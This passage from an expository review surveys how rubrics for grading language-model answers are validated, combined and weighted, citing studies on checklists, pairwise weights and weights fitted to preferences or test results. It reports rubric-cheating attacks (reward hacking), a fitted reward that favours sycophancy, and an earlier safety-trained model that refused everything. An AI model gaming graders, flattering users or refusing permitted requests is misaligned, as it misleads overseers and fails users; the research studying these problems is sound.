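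| PReMISE, before any repairs | .53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | .51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | .36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | .32 | 30% | 68.7% |

No method was best at everything. Verifiers agreed least about the Auto-Rubric items, but those items were the hardest to cheat and predicted preferences slightly better than the others. The Inverse CAI rubrics had the second-highest agreement but were the easiest to cheat. This is the clearest evidence in the study that agreement isn't validity, although Auto-Rubric is an odd case because its items applied to only 3% of the questions in the one data set where Roy and colleagues checked.

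The researchers rewrote items to say what the verifier should not reward, or to cap the score when something important was missing. These repairs lowered the share of successful attacks on their own rubrics from 46% to 36% and barely changed agreement between verifiers.

Language models did nearly all of this work, so the percentages are approximate. When three people checked the model that judges whether an attack succeeded, a majority agreed with 73% of the successes it reported. If that share holds for all the reported successes, the true rate before the repairs was closer to 34% than 46%. Roy and colleagues also note that stronger attackers might find more ways to cheat.

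A successful attack is good evidence against a rubric, because we can see that a reply about returns contradicts the shop's policy without checking an outcome. Failed attacks are weaker evidence in its favor. They show that the score is hard to get without doing what the item's writer intended, but the writer may have intended the wrong thing.

Checking a rubric against people's preferences has a similar weakness, since people can prefer an answer that won't help them. Roy and colleagues say their method isn't meant for rules that should override preferences, such as safety requirements.

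### What remains unknown, and some partial substitutes

None of these methods can reveal a mistake that everyone involved shares. If physicians, verifiers and users all believe that a kind of reassurance helps worried patients, an item that rewards it will pass the panel vote, get consistent marks, resist cheating and match people's preferences. Without outcomes, nobody can learn whether the reassurance helps, does nothing or does harm. Nor can anyone learn how large an effect is, which the writer of the stroke rubric needs to set the aspirin penalty.

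Developers can get part of the way with three kinds of evidence that are easier to collect than full outcome records.

A known-groups check tests whether two groups that should differ in the quality a test measures also get different scores. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitudes toward the church, on which church members and people who didn't go to church scored differently. Going to church isn't the same as liking the church, so the groups should overlap, but finding no difference would have been a serious problem for the scale.

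Park and Han's essays include a small test of this kind. The students' average score rose by 21.5 points from elementary school to high school, as it should if the rubric measures writing, but there were only two student essays at each level. The models' scores didn't rise steadily with the school level they were told to write for.

This method is weak because groups usually differ in many ways. Neurologists may write better advice about strokes than students, but they may also use more technical words, and a rubric that rewarded technical words would pass the test. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. Someone could take a good answer to the stroke question and add advice to drive to the hospital alone. None of the five items in the example mentions driving, so the score wouldn't change, and the rubric's writer would learn that an item is missing. This works only for errors already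 known to be harmful, usually from earlier research that followed patients.

A developer can't follow every user, but following a few hundred until their outcomes are known may be enough to tell whether the score predicts the outcome. If the two correlated .25 among 200 randomly chosen users, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .12 to .38. That would rule out a worthless rubric but wouldn't be precise enough to adjust the points. The sample has to be random, because users who answer a follow-up message may be the ones for whom things went well.

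Researchers could test a single item by giving one group of people the stroke answer in plain language and another group the same answer in medical language, then asking what they would do. If plain language raised the share who said they would call emergency services from 60% to 75%, a study with about 150 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People may act differently in a real emergency, but what they say they would do is closer to the outcome than a physician's opinion of the wording.

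**Cases with known answers.** Some questions that a rubric covers have answers a developer can check. The developer could use a general rubric for explanations to score solutions to mathematics problems, and see whether the explanations that score well also reach the right result. For medical advice, the developer could use old cases in which the diagnosis later became certain.

Known answers can also test the verifier. Rao and Callison-Burch used college chemistry exams that people had already graded item by item. Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after it saw five graded examples. They also built 100 artificial conversations with known flaws, such as a natural-sounding answer that is factually wrong. The same model matched the labels for factual accuracy 87% of the time but recognized only 14% of the answers that were too long.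 A rubric that penalized rambling would have had little effect with this verifier, however well its writer chose the points.

Success on questions with definite answers doesn't guarantee success on questions without them, because the two kinds may differ. Goldberg also generalized from checkable cases to uncheckable ones with his models of the judge. This is safer when the same rubric items matter in both. An item for whether each claim is true can carry over from chemistry to medicine more easily than an item for whether the answer is reassuring, because a chemistry exam doesn't test reassurance.

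## When AI answers are graded, does adding up rubric items beat an overall verdict, and do the weights matter?

A language model usually grades answers better when it has a list of items to check than when it only gives an overall verdict. It is less clear that adding up the items by a fixed rule helps. In two experiments on medical questions, an overall verdict from a judge that had read the list worked better than the sum. In most tests the weights have made only a small difference, but with ordinary weights, an answer that fails a required item can make up the lost points on other items.

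Much of this evidence is indirect. Researchers often train one copy of a small model on each method's grades and see which copy improves most. This shows which grades are most useful for training, and those are not always the most accurate.

### Grading with and without a list

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of grading answers to 130,000 requests that people had typed to chatbots. A language model wrote a checklist for each request and gave every item an importance weight from 0 to 100. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each request, and a larger model judged which was better. In one version, the judge scored both answers on every checklist item, and the answer with the higher weighted average won. In the other, it gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100, with no checklist. The researchers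 then trained a copy of the small model on each set of choices.

| Test | Before training | Trained on overall scores | Trained on checklist scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 82.6 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how many stated requirements an answer meets, so they may favor a model trained on checklists. In the last two, a language model compares the answers with GPT-4's, which is closer to an overall verdict. Checklist training helped on all five tests, and training on overall scores helped on none.

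Random noise in the judge's scores is unlikely to explain the gap, because in both versions the researchers averaged 25 runs of every score. More likely, the judge without a checklist lacked clear criteria. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, it gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. When the same judge scored the checklist items, the correct translation got 95 and the jumble got 0.

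The checklist version also benefited from computer programs that checked some items, such as whether a certain word appeared, but these account for only part of its gain. On FollowBench, the share of answers that met every requirement was 71.4% before training, 73.8% after checklist training without the programs, and 75.3% with them.

The checklist did less well against reward models, which also give one overall score but learn to do so from people's choices between answers. The researchers tested both on RewardBench, a collection of pairs of answers with the better one labeled. The checklist picked the better answer in 90.0% of ordinary chat pairs, compared with 96.9% for a reward model called ArmoRM, and in 71.4% of safety pairs, compared with 90.5%. It beat ArmoRM only on difficult chat questions (80.7% against 76.8%), where another reward model, Skywork, reached 89.9%.

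This is what we would expect from the older research, since the reward models had learned from the kind of judgment that the test measures. The reward models were, however, less reliable for training. Training on Skywork's scores raised the small model's AlpacaEval result to 44.8, compared with 36.2 for the checklist, but lowered its FollowBench result to 79.4.

### Reading the list or adding it up

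The checklist experiment both gave the judge a list and used a fixed rule to combine the item scores. Gunjal and colleagues tested these two changes separately. They compared a rating from a judge that had no list with the two versions described earlier, the weighted sum and the single rating from a verifier that reads the whole list.

The researchers trained a small model on each kind of score and tested it on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench scores answers by a weighted sum of items that physicians wrote, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Training on a single rating from a verifier that had read the list gave the best results overall. It beat training on a rating made without a list by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. If anything, HealthBench should have favored adding up items, because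 its own scores are calculated that way.

GPT-4o-mini provided the training scores and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would get a better HealthBench result than its answers deserve. The science questions avoid this problem, and the gain on them was much smaller.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges on fixed answers to 3,027 HealthBench questions. Each question had an answer that clinicians had approved, and a language model made a worse copy of it, for example by removing a safety warning. People screened the copies to confirm that they were worse. Judges of several sizes then rated all the answers from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric. The rubric helped every judge tell the better answer from the worse one, and helped the smaller judges most.

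A language model wrote these rubrics after seeing a reference answer. If that was the approved answer, the rubric hinted at which of the two the judge should prefer. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less but were still better than no rubric. Since the judges gave overall ratings in every condition, the test supports using a rubric but doesn't show whether adding up its items helps.

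*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the comparison with another small model, Qwen3-4B, and medical rubrics of 20 to 30 items. The researchers tested the model on separate HealthBench criteria, agreed on by physicians and kept out of training. It scored 36.7 after training on an overall rating of the whole list and 26.0 after training on the weighted sum. Both scores are well below the 54.1 it scored before training, a problem discussed in a later section. In science, the overall rating had little advantage over the sum.

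These results look different from the older ones, in which a simple sum beat the overall ratings of Yu and Kuncel's psychologists and roughly tied with clinicians' summary ratings on the HCR-20. A judge that has just read a list written for one question may combine the items sensibly because it can give more weight to an item that matters more in that case, which a fixed sum can't do unless its weights are right.

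### Why equal weights are not equal in effect

An earlier section showed that an item on which answers rarely differ has little influence on their ranking, however many points it carries. The verifier's mistakes also change an item's influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure this by the gap between the verifier's average score for answers that satisfy the item and its average score for answers that don't:

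effective weight = weight × gap

With yes-or-no marks, a perfect verifier has a gap of 1 on every item. Suppose a verifier applying the stroke rubric marks yes for 95% of the answers that use plain language and 5% of those that don't. The gap is .90, so this 3-point item has an effective weight of 2.7. The verifier does worse on whether an answer explains that temporary symptoms can still signal a stroke, marking yes for 80% of the answers that explain this and 40% of those that don't. The gap is .40, so this 6-point item has an effective weight of only 2.4.

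Fan and colleagues measured the gaps of a small verifier, Mistral-7B, on PointRubric, a data set that records whether each answer really satisfies each item. For yes-or-no marks, the average gap was .71 and the standard deviation was .37. Each gap came from a handful of answers to one question, so part of that spread is chance.

Uneven gaps can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rubric has three items with equal weights and gaps of .3, .4 and .9. One answer satisfies the first two items, and another satisfies only the third. The first answer should win by two items to one, but on average its score will be lower, by (.3 + .4 − .9)/3 = −.07. Fan and colleagues split any such difference into three parts:

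difference in scores = base signal + imbalance + leftover error

The base signal is the difference there would be if every item had the average gap, here .53/3 = .18 in favor of the first answer. The imbalance is the effect of the unequal gaps, here −.24. The leftover error, which the example ignores, is how far the verifier's scores for these two answers are from its usual scores. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer and 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

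Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling every item so that its gap was 1, but the rankings got worse. This happened even though they used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. With Mistral-7B's original scores, the share of questions with all answers ranked correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. With a better verifier, Qwen3.6-27B, on a data set of longer rubrics, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%.

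The repair fails because the verifier can barely assess items with a small gap, and rescaling them magnifies its errors along with the gap. Without rescaling, these poorly measured items have less influence, which is often sensible. Limiting how far any one item could move the total worked better, raising the figure for the longer rubrics from 37.0% to 42.1%.

### Do official weights improve the ranking?

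In those experiments, the true ranking was based on the number of items that each answer satisfied. That definition favors equal weights, so it can't show whether unequal weights are better. To compare sets of weights, Fan and colleagues therefore based the true ranking on the officially weighted total, calculated from the true labels. The data set classes each item as "hard" or "soft", and its official weights are 3 for hard items and 1 for soft ones.

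This test should favor the official weights. Fan and colleagues ran it in ten settings, pairing each of two verifiers with five ways of turning its scores into a total. Compared with equal weights, the official weights raised the share of perfectly ranked questions in four settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two.

The changes were also tiny. The percentages imply a test set of about 521 questions, so the four decreases amount to between two and five questions each, and the largest increase, from 56.8% to 58.5%, amounts to nine. This looks like the flat maximum, with verifier errors large enough to hide any difference the weights make.

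Weights that a small network learned from labeled examples did better, raising the share in nine of the ten settings. The gains were 5.2 and 2.1 points in the two settings that used yes-or-no marks, and at most 2 points in the other eight. Yes-or-no marks often produce ties, which unequal weights can break. The network also received the verifier's scores, so it may have been correcting for the verifier as well as learning which items mattered.

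### Asking which of two items matters more

Fan and colleagues checked their rankings against totals of the same items. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, used outside labels, on six sets of answer pairs with the better answer marked. All the methods used the same items and the same verifier's marks, and differed only in their weights.

Their own method sets the weights by having a language model, GPT-4.1, compare two items at a time. The model picks the item that should lower an answer's score more if the answer fails it, or picks neither. The researchers run each pair in both orders and treat the items as equal if the results disagree. When one item wins, the method aims to give it a fixed multiple of the other's weight. For example, if the multiple is 3, item A beats items B and C, and B and C tie, then weights of .6, .2 and .2 satisfy all three comparisons.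 Larger sets of comparisons usually conflict somewhere, so the method finds compromise weights and prompts the model to reconsider if the conflict is serious.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the better answer. In the "direct" column, a language model assigned the weights all at once. The next column uses importance categories like those of Gunjal and colleagues, such as "essential" and "optional".

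| Set of answers | Equal | Direct | Categories | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| Chat-Hard | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| Precise-IF | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 76.2 |

The pairwise weights did best on all six sets, beating equal weights by an average of 2.6 points. Equal weights were wrong about 27% of the time, so the pairwise weights corrected about a tenth of those mistakes. Category weights gained 1.5 points on average, and directly assigned weights gained almost nothing.

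ResearchQA's labels record which answers people preferred, but JudgeBench's mark which answer is correct, and Precise-IF tests whether an answer follows exact instructions. Yang and colleagues chose the multiple, and the level of conflict that triggers a second look, separately for each set. This probably makes their method look slightly better than it is.

Accuracy rose once the multiple reached 2 and then stayed about the same at higher multiples. Knowing which items were more important helped, but knowing how much more important they were did not, as in McClelland's example of the cars. Some of the gain may also come from not counting the same thing twice. A rival method that ignored importance and gave less weight to items that tended to go together gained 1.7 points on average.

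Yang and colleagues then used the scores as training rewards for three small models. The table gives results on BiGGen Bench, a test of nine abilities scored out of 100.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.2 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.8 |

Training with pairwise weights improved the models 1.7 to 3.2 times as much as training with equal weights, so weights seem to matter more here than in grading fixed answers. But GPT-4.1 both provided the weights and graded the final test, which would favor models trained with those weights.

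### Changing the verifier or the items matters more

The choice of verifier affects accuracy far more than the choice of weights does. On JudgeBench, equally weighted rubrics picked the correct answer 58.9% of the time when GPT-4.1-mini marked the items and 80.2% of the time when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Yang and colleagues tried five verifiers, and switching from equal to pairwise weights added 1 to 3 points with each. Fan and colleagues kept the weights equal and raised the share of perfectly ranked questions from 75.3% to 84.9% by replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B.

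Leaving out items also tends to do more harm than getting the weights wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with the importance labels, it scored 37.2% on HealthBench. Without the labels it scored 38.8%, and with only the essential items it scored 34.9%. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as in the older calculations.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, found a similar pattern for AI agents, which use tools such as web search or a file system to carry out tasks. Their rubric covers safe choice of tools, safe instructions to those tools, safe replies to the user, and helpfulness. They compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a language model chose for each task. In three models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, while scores for using tools correctly changed by −1.0 to +0.8 points.

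The researchers then removed whole dimensions from the rubric and retrained one of the models. Without the dimension for safe replies, its safety score fell by 12.0 points, from 84.1 to 72.1. Without the one for safe choice of tools, it fell by 5.7. Removing the dimension for safe instructions raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered the tool-use score by 3.8. These weights applied to four broad dimensions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the weights on individual items. However, the tests include simulated attacks that record whether an agent does something harmful. That is closer to an outcome than another model's opinion of the answer.

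### When one item is essential

The flat maximum is least helpful when failing one item makes an answer worthless. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of France. One answer says Paris. The other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher under equal weights.

Suppose the rubric has only those three items. If correctness has three times the weight of each of the others, the right answer wins by .6 to .4. But if the rubric adds two style items, and the wrong answer satisfies those too, the wrong answer wins by 4/7 to 3/7. Correctness may therefore need more weight in a longer rubric.

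Medical rubrics with 20 to 30 items have this problem. Before training anything, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited a model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how the weighted sum changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Mentioning a checklist item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it.

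The researchers tried to solve this by changing the weights. They tripled the weight of the critical items, which were 13.5% of the total, gave no weight to formatting items or duplicates, and penalized answers for unnecessary tests. If all items started with equal weight, the critical ones went from about an eighth of the available points to more than a third. After training with the new weights, the model scored 25.3 on the physicians' criteria, no better than the 26.0 it scored with the original weights.

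Changing how the items combined did help. The researchers sorted the same items, word for word, into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer satisfied every item in it. The model trained on these scores reached 34.9. A further version rewrote each group as a short description that also named a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that would cancel the group's credit. With this version, recommending an unnecessary test lowered an answer's score by 5.8 points, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2, because credit from other groups could make up for a failed one.

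## Can rubric weights be learned from preferences or outcomes?

Software can learn a rubric's weights from examples, much as Sarbin's formula got its weights from the grades of earlier students. The examples are usually pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Most methods use a person's or a language model's choice as the label, and few use a later outcome, such as whether a program worked.

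The source of the labels determines what the weights mean. Weights fitted to choices describe what the chooser tends to reward, so they resemble Goldberg's models of the judge. Only weights fitted to results are actuarial in the older sense. The pairwise weights of Yang and colleagues belong to neither group. GPT-4.1 compared the items without seeing any answers, so the weights are a stated opinion, like the points a physician assigns to an item.

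### The usual algorithm

Suppose a rubric for the stroke question has three yes-or-no items: the answer tells the user to call emergency services, explains that temporary symptoms can still signal a stroke, and uses plain language. Each weight starts at 1, and an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the items it satisfies.

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to connect scores with choices. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B,

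chance that someone prefers A = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

After each choice, the algorithm corrects the weight of every item on which the two answers differ. The size of the correction is the chance that the model had given to the rejected answer, so a surprising choice causes a large correction. Items that only the preferred answer satisfies gain that amount, and items that only the rejected answer satisfies lose it. Three comparisons might go like this:

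1. Answer A tells the user to call and explains the danger, while B only uses plain language. A leads by 2 to 1 and has a 73% chance. The person chooses A, so the first two items gain .27 and plain language loses .27.
2. A only tells the user to call, while B explains the danger in plain language. B leads by 2.00 to 1.27 and has a 68% chance. The person chooses B, so the emergency item loses .32 and the other two gain .32.
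3. A only tells the user to call, while B only uses plain language. B has a 53% chance. The person chooses B, so the emergency item loses .47 and plain language gains .47.

| Weights | Call emergency services | Explain the danger | Plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After comparison 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 | .73 |
| After comparison 2 | .94 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| After comparison 3 | .47 | 1.59 | 1.53 |

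The emergency item gets the smallest weight because two of the three people preferred an answer without it. Suppose that in every pair, the reader of answer A reached a hospital sooner. If we use these outcomes as labels instead of the preferences, the same three steps give weights of 2.08, .59 and −.08.

In practice, software works through hundreds or thousands of comparisons in smaller steps, and usually adds a penalty that keeps weights from growing large on little evidence. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single score for each answer can explain people's choices. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores fits all three preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether the model recovers people's real preferences when this assumption fails.

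### Fitting weights to people's judgments

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) applies this method to people's choices between answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Each person compared an answer that drew on stored personal information, such as their job and tastes, with one that did not. The researchers kept 291 pairs in which someone strongly preferred one answer. A language model used some of the pairs to propose items that might explain the choices, ending with 12 in one run. Some items were judgments, such as whether the stored information justified what an answer assumed about the user, and others were counts, such as the number of headings. A regression then set the weights, and the researchers tested them on people whose choices they had not used for fitting.

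| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always pick the answer without personal information | 55.0% |
| Language model, overall verdict, no list | 58.1% |
| Language model, overall verdict after reading the list | 59.6% |
| Weighted sum with fitted weights | 72.8% |

The list alone hardly helped the language model, while the fitted sum was right 13 points more often. Part of that advantage comes from the regression having seen how other people chose, which the language model had not. The experiment shows that fitting to choices works, but it doesn't separate the benefit of fitting from the benefit of adding up.

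There may be little room for improvement. Ten participants judged some pairs again three days later, and when they had strongly preferred an answer the first time, they picked it again 74% of the time. That figure comes from only 46 pairs, so it could easily be off by ten points.

The three largest weights were for more headings than the other answer (.65), greater length (.57), and the relevance of the personal information (.39). These weights show that people like long answers with headings, but not whether such answers help them more.

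Rao and Callison-Burch modeled the judge even more literally, using college chemistry exams. Their data recorded which rubric items each student satisfied and the total the graders gave, but not how many points each item was worth. For each question, they ran a regression to find the points that best reproduced the totals. On three of the four questions, the fitted points explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the totals, and most items came out worth close to one or two points, as the graders had evidently intended.

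On the fourth question, the regression explained only 54% of the variance. The graders had given 13 students full marks without marking any item as satisfied, apparently because the final answers were right. The regression could recover a fixed rule but not a holistic judgment. It would have recovered badly chosen point values just as precisely, because the data included no measure of the students' chemistry knowledge other than these grades.

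### Fitting weights to written principles

A developer who already knows which answers should rank higher can fit rubric weights without asking people to choose between answers. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI to teach models which requests to refuse, and how. At the time, companies mostly trained models on the score of a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers, but those choices could be a poor guide to safety. Some of OpenAI's annotators favored answers that sent people at risk of self-harm to an American hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

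Mu and colleagues broke a simplified example of a safety policy into simple statements, such as "Response contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true of an answer. Rules based on the policy ranked the possible answers. For a request that the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranked above a judgmental one, which ranked above an answer with forbidden content. Another model wrote four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 conversations.

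The training reward was the old reward model's score plus a weighted sum of 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should refuse firmly, refuse gently or comply. To set the weights, the researchers minimized this penalty over all pairs of answers:

penalty = max(0, 1 + total for the worse answer − total for the better answer)

The penalty is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. The weights are therefore chosen to make the reward model's rankings follow the policy. They don't describe a judge's choices or any outcome, and they can only be as good as the policy.

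Researchers on the team then compared the model trained with rules to one trained on human safety ratings, without knowing which model had written each answer. The model trained with rules avoided forbidden content in 97.3% of its answers and complied with 97.0% of the safe requests. The other model avoided forbidden content every time but complied with only 84.7% of the safe requests. The comparison may have been unfair to the human ratings. An earlier version of the model trained on them refused everything because too few examples marked needless refusals as bad. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, but some of the imbalance may have remained.

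Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand in a smaller model. They gave 1 to the best class of answer, −1 to the worst, and evenly spaced values to those in between.

| Weights | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests accepted | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

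On the first two measures, the hand-set weights made a different trade-off and weren't clearly worse, but they did worse on the style of the refusals. The rubric's weighted sum was added to the reward model's score, and the hand-set weights were too small to outweigh that score. If the rubric were the only score, multiplying every weight by ten wouldn't change how it ranks answers. A developer who adds a rubric to another reward has to get the overall size of the weights right as well as their proportions.

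Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from a much longer document, the constitution in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They used a language model to turn it into 329 items, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. They fitted weights for only 89, because on many items the two answers being compared nearly always got the same mark, and a comparison provides no information about an item's weight when the marks are the same.

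They repeated the procedure with three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored the candidate answers on the 89 items. It then read the whole constitution and ranked the answers by picking the one that best followed it, then the best of the rest, and so on. The researchers fitted each model's item weights to about 800 of its rankings with a method that treats every pick as a choice among the remaining answers.

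Goldberg's regression predicted a psychologist's ratings from test scores, and this one predicts the rankings of a language model, Gemma, from marks that Gemma also gave. If Gemma misinterprets a principle, the error can affect the marks, the rankings and the weights.

To check the fitted rewards, Gaebler and colleagues compared them with five published reward models on questions where helpfulness and safety conflict. For Gemma and Qwen, the rubric's ranking agreed with the five models about as well as those models agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS, the rank correlations were only .35 to .45, and agreement was lower on the other topics they tested. Close agreement would show that the rankings are plausible, but the researchers caution that it isn't necessarily desirable, because reward models often learn people's bad habits too.

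One such habit, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), was visible in the weights themselves. The constitution discourages it, but Gemma's fitted weight for sycophancy was positive, so training on the reward would have encouraged it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

With 89 overlapping items, a weight can have an unexpected sign because it compensates for another item, as in the suppression examples earlier. This is harmless if the formula only predicts rankings, but if flattery gets a positive weight, a model trained on the formula is rewarded for flattery. Gaebler and colleagues therefore tried a version that required weights of zero or more for desirable behaviors and zero or less for undesirable ones. The main results were similar. This is close to Dawes's division of labor, in which people choose the direction of each item and the rest is estimated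 from data.

### Fitting weights to test results

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, fitted item weights to an outcome observed after the judgment. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. An AI agent tries to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Because attempts are long and expensive, the researchers wanted to score them partway through.

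The researchers first collected several attempts at each problem along with the test results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared the attempts, wrote rubric items that might separate the successful ones from the others, and gave each item a weight. The researchers kept a new version of the rubric only if it ordered the attempts more accurately. They found that the items were usually sensible, but the weights were often too high for secondary behavior and too low for the main reason attempts failed.

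A search then replaced those weights, separately for each problem. It started from several sets of weights, such as equal weights on a few items. It changed one weight at a time to whichever value between 0 and 5 put the most pairs of attempts in the right order, then tried replacing used items with unused ones. At most six items could have a weight above zero. To keep the weights from depending on small marking errors, the search scored each set on 200 copies of the marks with random mistakes added.

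On 3,410 pairs of attempts with different test results, GPT-5.6 Sol's original weights picked the better attempt 66.4% of the time, and the fitted weights did so 72.9% of the time. Changing only the weights, and not the items or marks, therefore removed about a fifth of the mistakes.

This gain is probably overstated. The researchers hadn't used those 3,410 pairs for fitting, but they had used other pairs that contained the same attempts. Suppose attempt A passed while B and C failed. Adjusting the weights to rank A above B tends to raise A's score, which also helps rank A above C in the test. A proper cross-validation would hold out whole attempts.

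The rubrics were later used to train a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by scoring its new attempts. Their scores agreed with the test results on 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Yao and colleagues note that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the new attempts came from a model that was changing as it trained. They didn't report how the original weights performed on the new attempts, so we don't know how much of the gain from fitting carried over to them.

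Even so, the model trained with the rubrics solved 51.6% of the test problems, compared with 49.7% for a model trained on the test results and 44.5% before training. The margins of error are about one point and don't include variation between training runs. The imperfect rubric score may have worked partly because it distinguished between more attempts. The researchers discarded groups in which every attempt got the same score, which removed 34% of groups when the reward was the test results and 10% when it was the rubrics.

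### Learning the items as well

The older research suggests that choosing the items matters more than weighting them, so developers have also tried to learn the items from preferences. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Auto-Rubric, one of the six methods in Roy and colleagues' audit. For each pair of answers, a language model writes items that explain why one was better. A judge then uses the items to choose between the two answers. If the judge picks the wrong one, the language model revises the items and tries again.

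This produces many overlapping items, so a second step selects a small set that covers as many different ideas as possible. The selection is based on the items' meanings, not on how well each one predicts preferences on other pairs. An item can therefore be selected because it is unusual, even though it may explain only a single choice.

Xie and colleagues used only 70 preference pairs to produce a rubric of about 60 items under five headings. With this rubric, the small model Qwen3-8B picked the better answer in 80.9% of cases on the RewardBench2 test, 6.5 points more than without it. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs got 78.2%. Because Qwen3-8B was already right about 74% of the time without the rubric, this doesn't mean that 70 pairs contain as much information as 26 million.

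Xie and colleagues used answer pairs from two sources, one labeled by people and the other scored by GPT-4. The procedure is the same for both, but the second yields a list of qualities that GPT-4 scores highly.

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write a new list for each question. A large model first examines both answers in a pair and must support each criticism with a quotation. It then writes a short list of items that explain the preference, and the researchers keep the list only if a judge that reads it picks the preferred answer. About 3,000 examples were enough to train a smaller model to write such lists. With these lists, an 8-billion-parameter judge with no training of its own averaged 85.8% accuracy on three sets of labeled pairs. The best conventional reward model in the comparison was much larger and averaged 81.4%.

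Before building their method, Liu and colleagues examined an existing collection of rubrics, most of which had at least seven items. When they deleted a few items at random from the training data, the resulting reward model's accuracy stayed within half a point of 95.7%. They concluded that many of the items were redundant. The reward model may instead have relied mostly on the answers and made little use of the items.

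In both methods, a judge reads the finished list and gives an overall verdict, so the items have no weights. The preferences instead determine which items are on the list. An item that people never reward, such as a warning they find annoying, is unlikely to appear on it.

### Items that appear only once

The VRAG's developers could fit points to its 12 items because all 618 offenders they studied had a score on every item. HealthBench has 48,562 items, which physicians wrote for particular conversations. An item about a drooping face doesn't apply to a question on pancreatic cancer, so answers to that question can't help set the item's weight.

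Even at the low end of Dawes's estimate, 15 cases per item, fitting HealthBench's weights would take about 730,000 answers with known outcomes, or roughly 146 for each of its 5,000 conversations. Those weights would not apply to the next patient's question.

The studies that did fit weights avoided this problem by using the same items many times.

| Study | Where the same items recur | Weights to fit | Data for fitting |
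|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Every question | 12 | 291 choices by people |
| Mu and colleagues | Every request that calls for the same kind of response | 18 to 23 | Four ranked answers to each of about 6,700 conversations |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Every question | 89 | About 800 rankings by a model |
| Yao and colleagues | Every attempt at one problem | Up to 6 per problem | 13,639 pairs of attempts over all problems |

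Yao and colleagues' approach suits programming because an agent can attempt the same problem many times and a computer can test every attempt. A patient with a suspected stroke can't go through the same evening eight times, so we can't compare the outcomes of eight different answers.

Another solution is to pool items by type. Gunjal and colleagues' four categories (essential, important, optional and pitfall) need only four weights, however many items there are. At 15 cases per weight, 60 outcomes might be enough for a first estimate, though a few hundred would be safer. Pooling assumes that an essential item in one conversation matters as much as one in any other. If the physicians who sort items into categories disagree about what is essential, the fitted weight will average over their disagreement.

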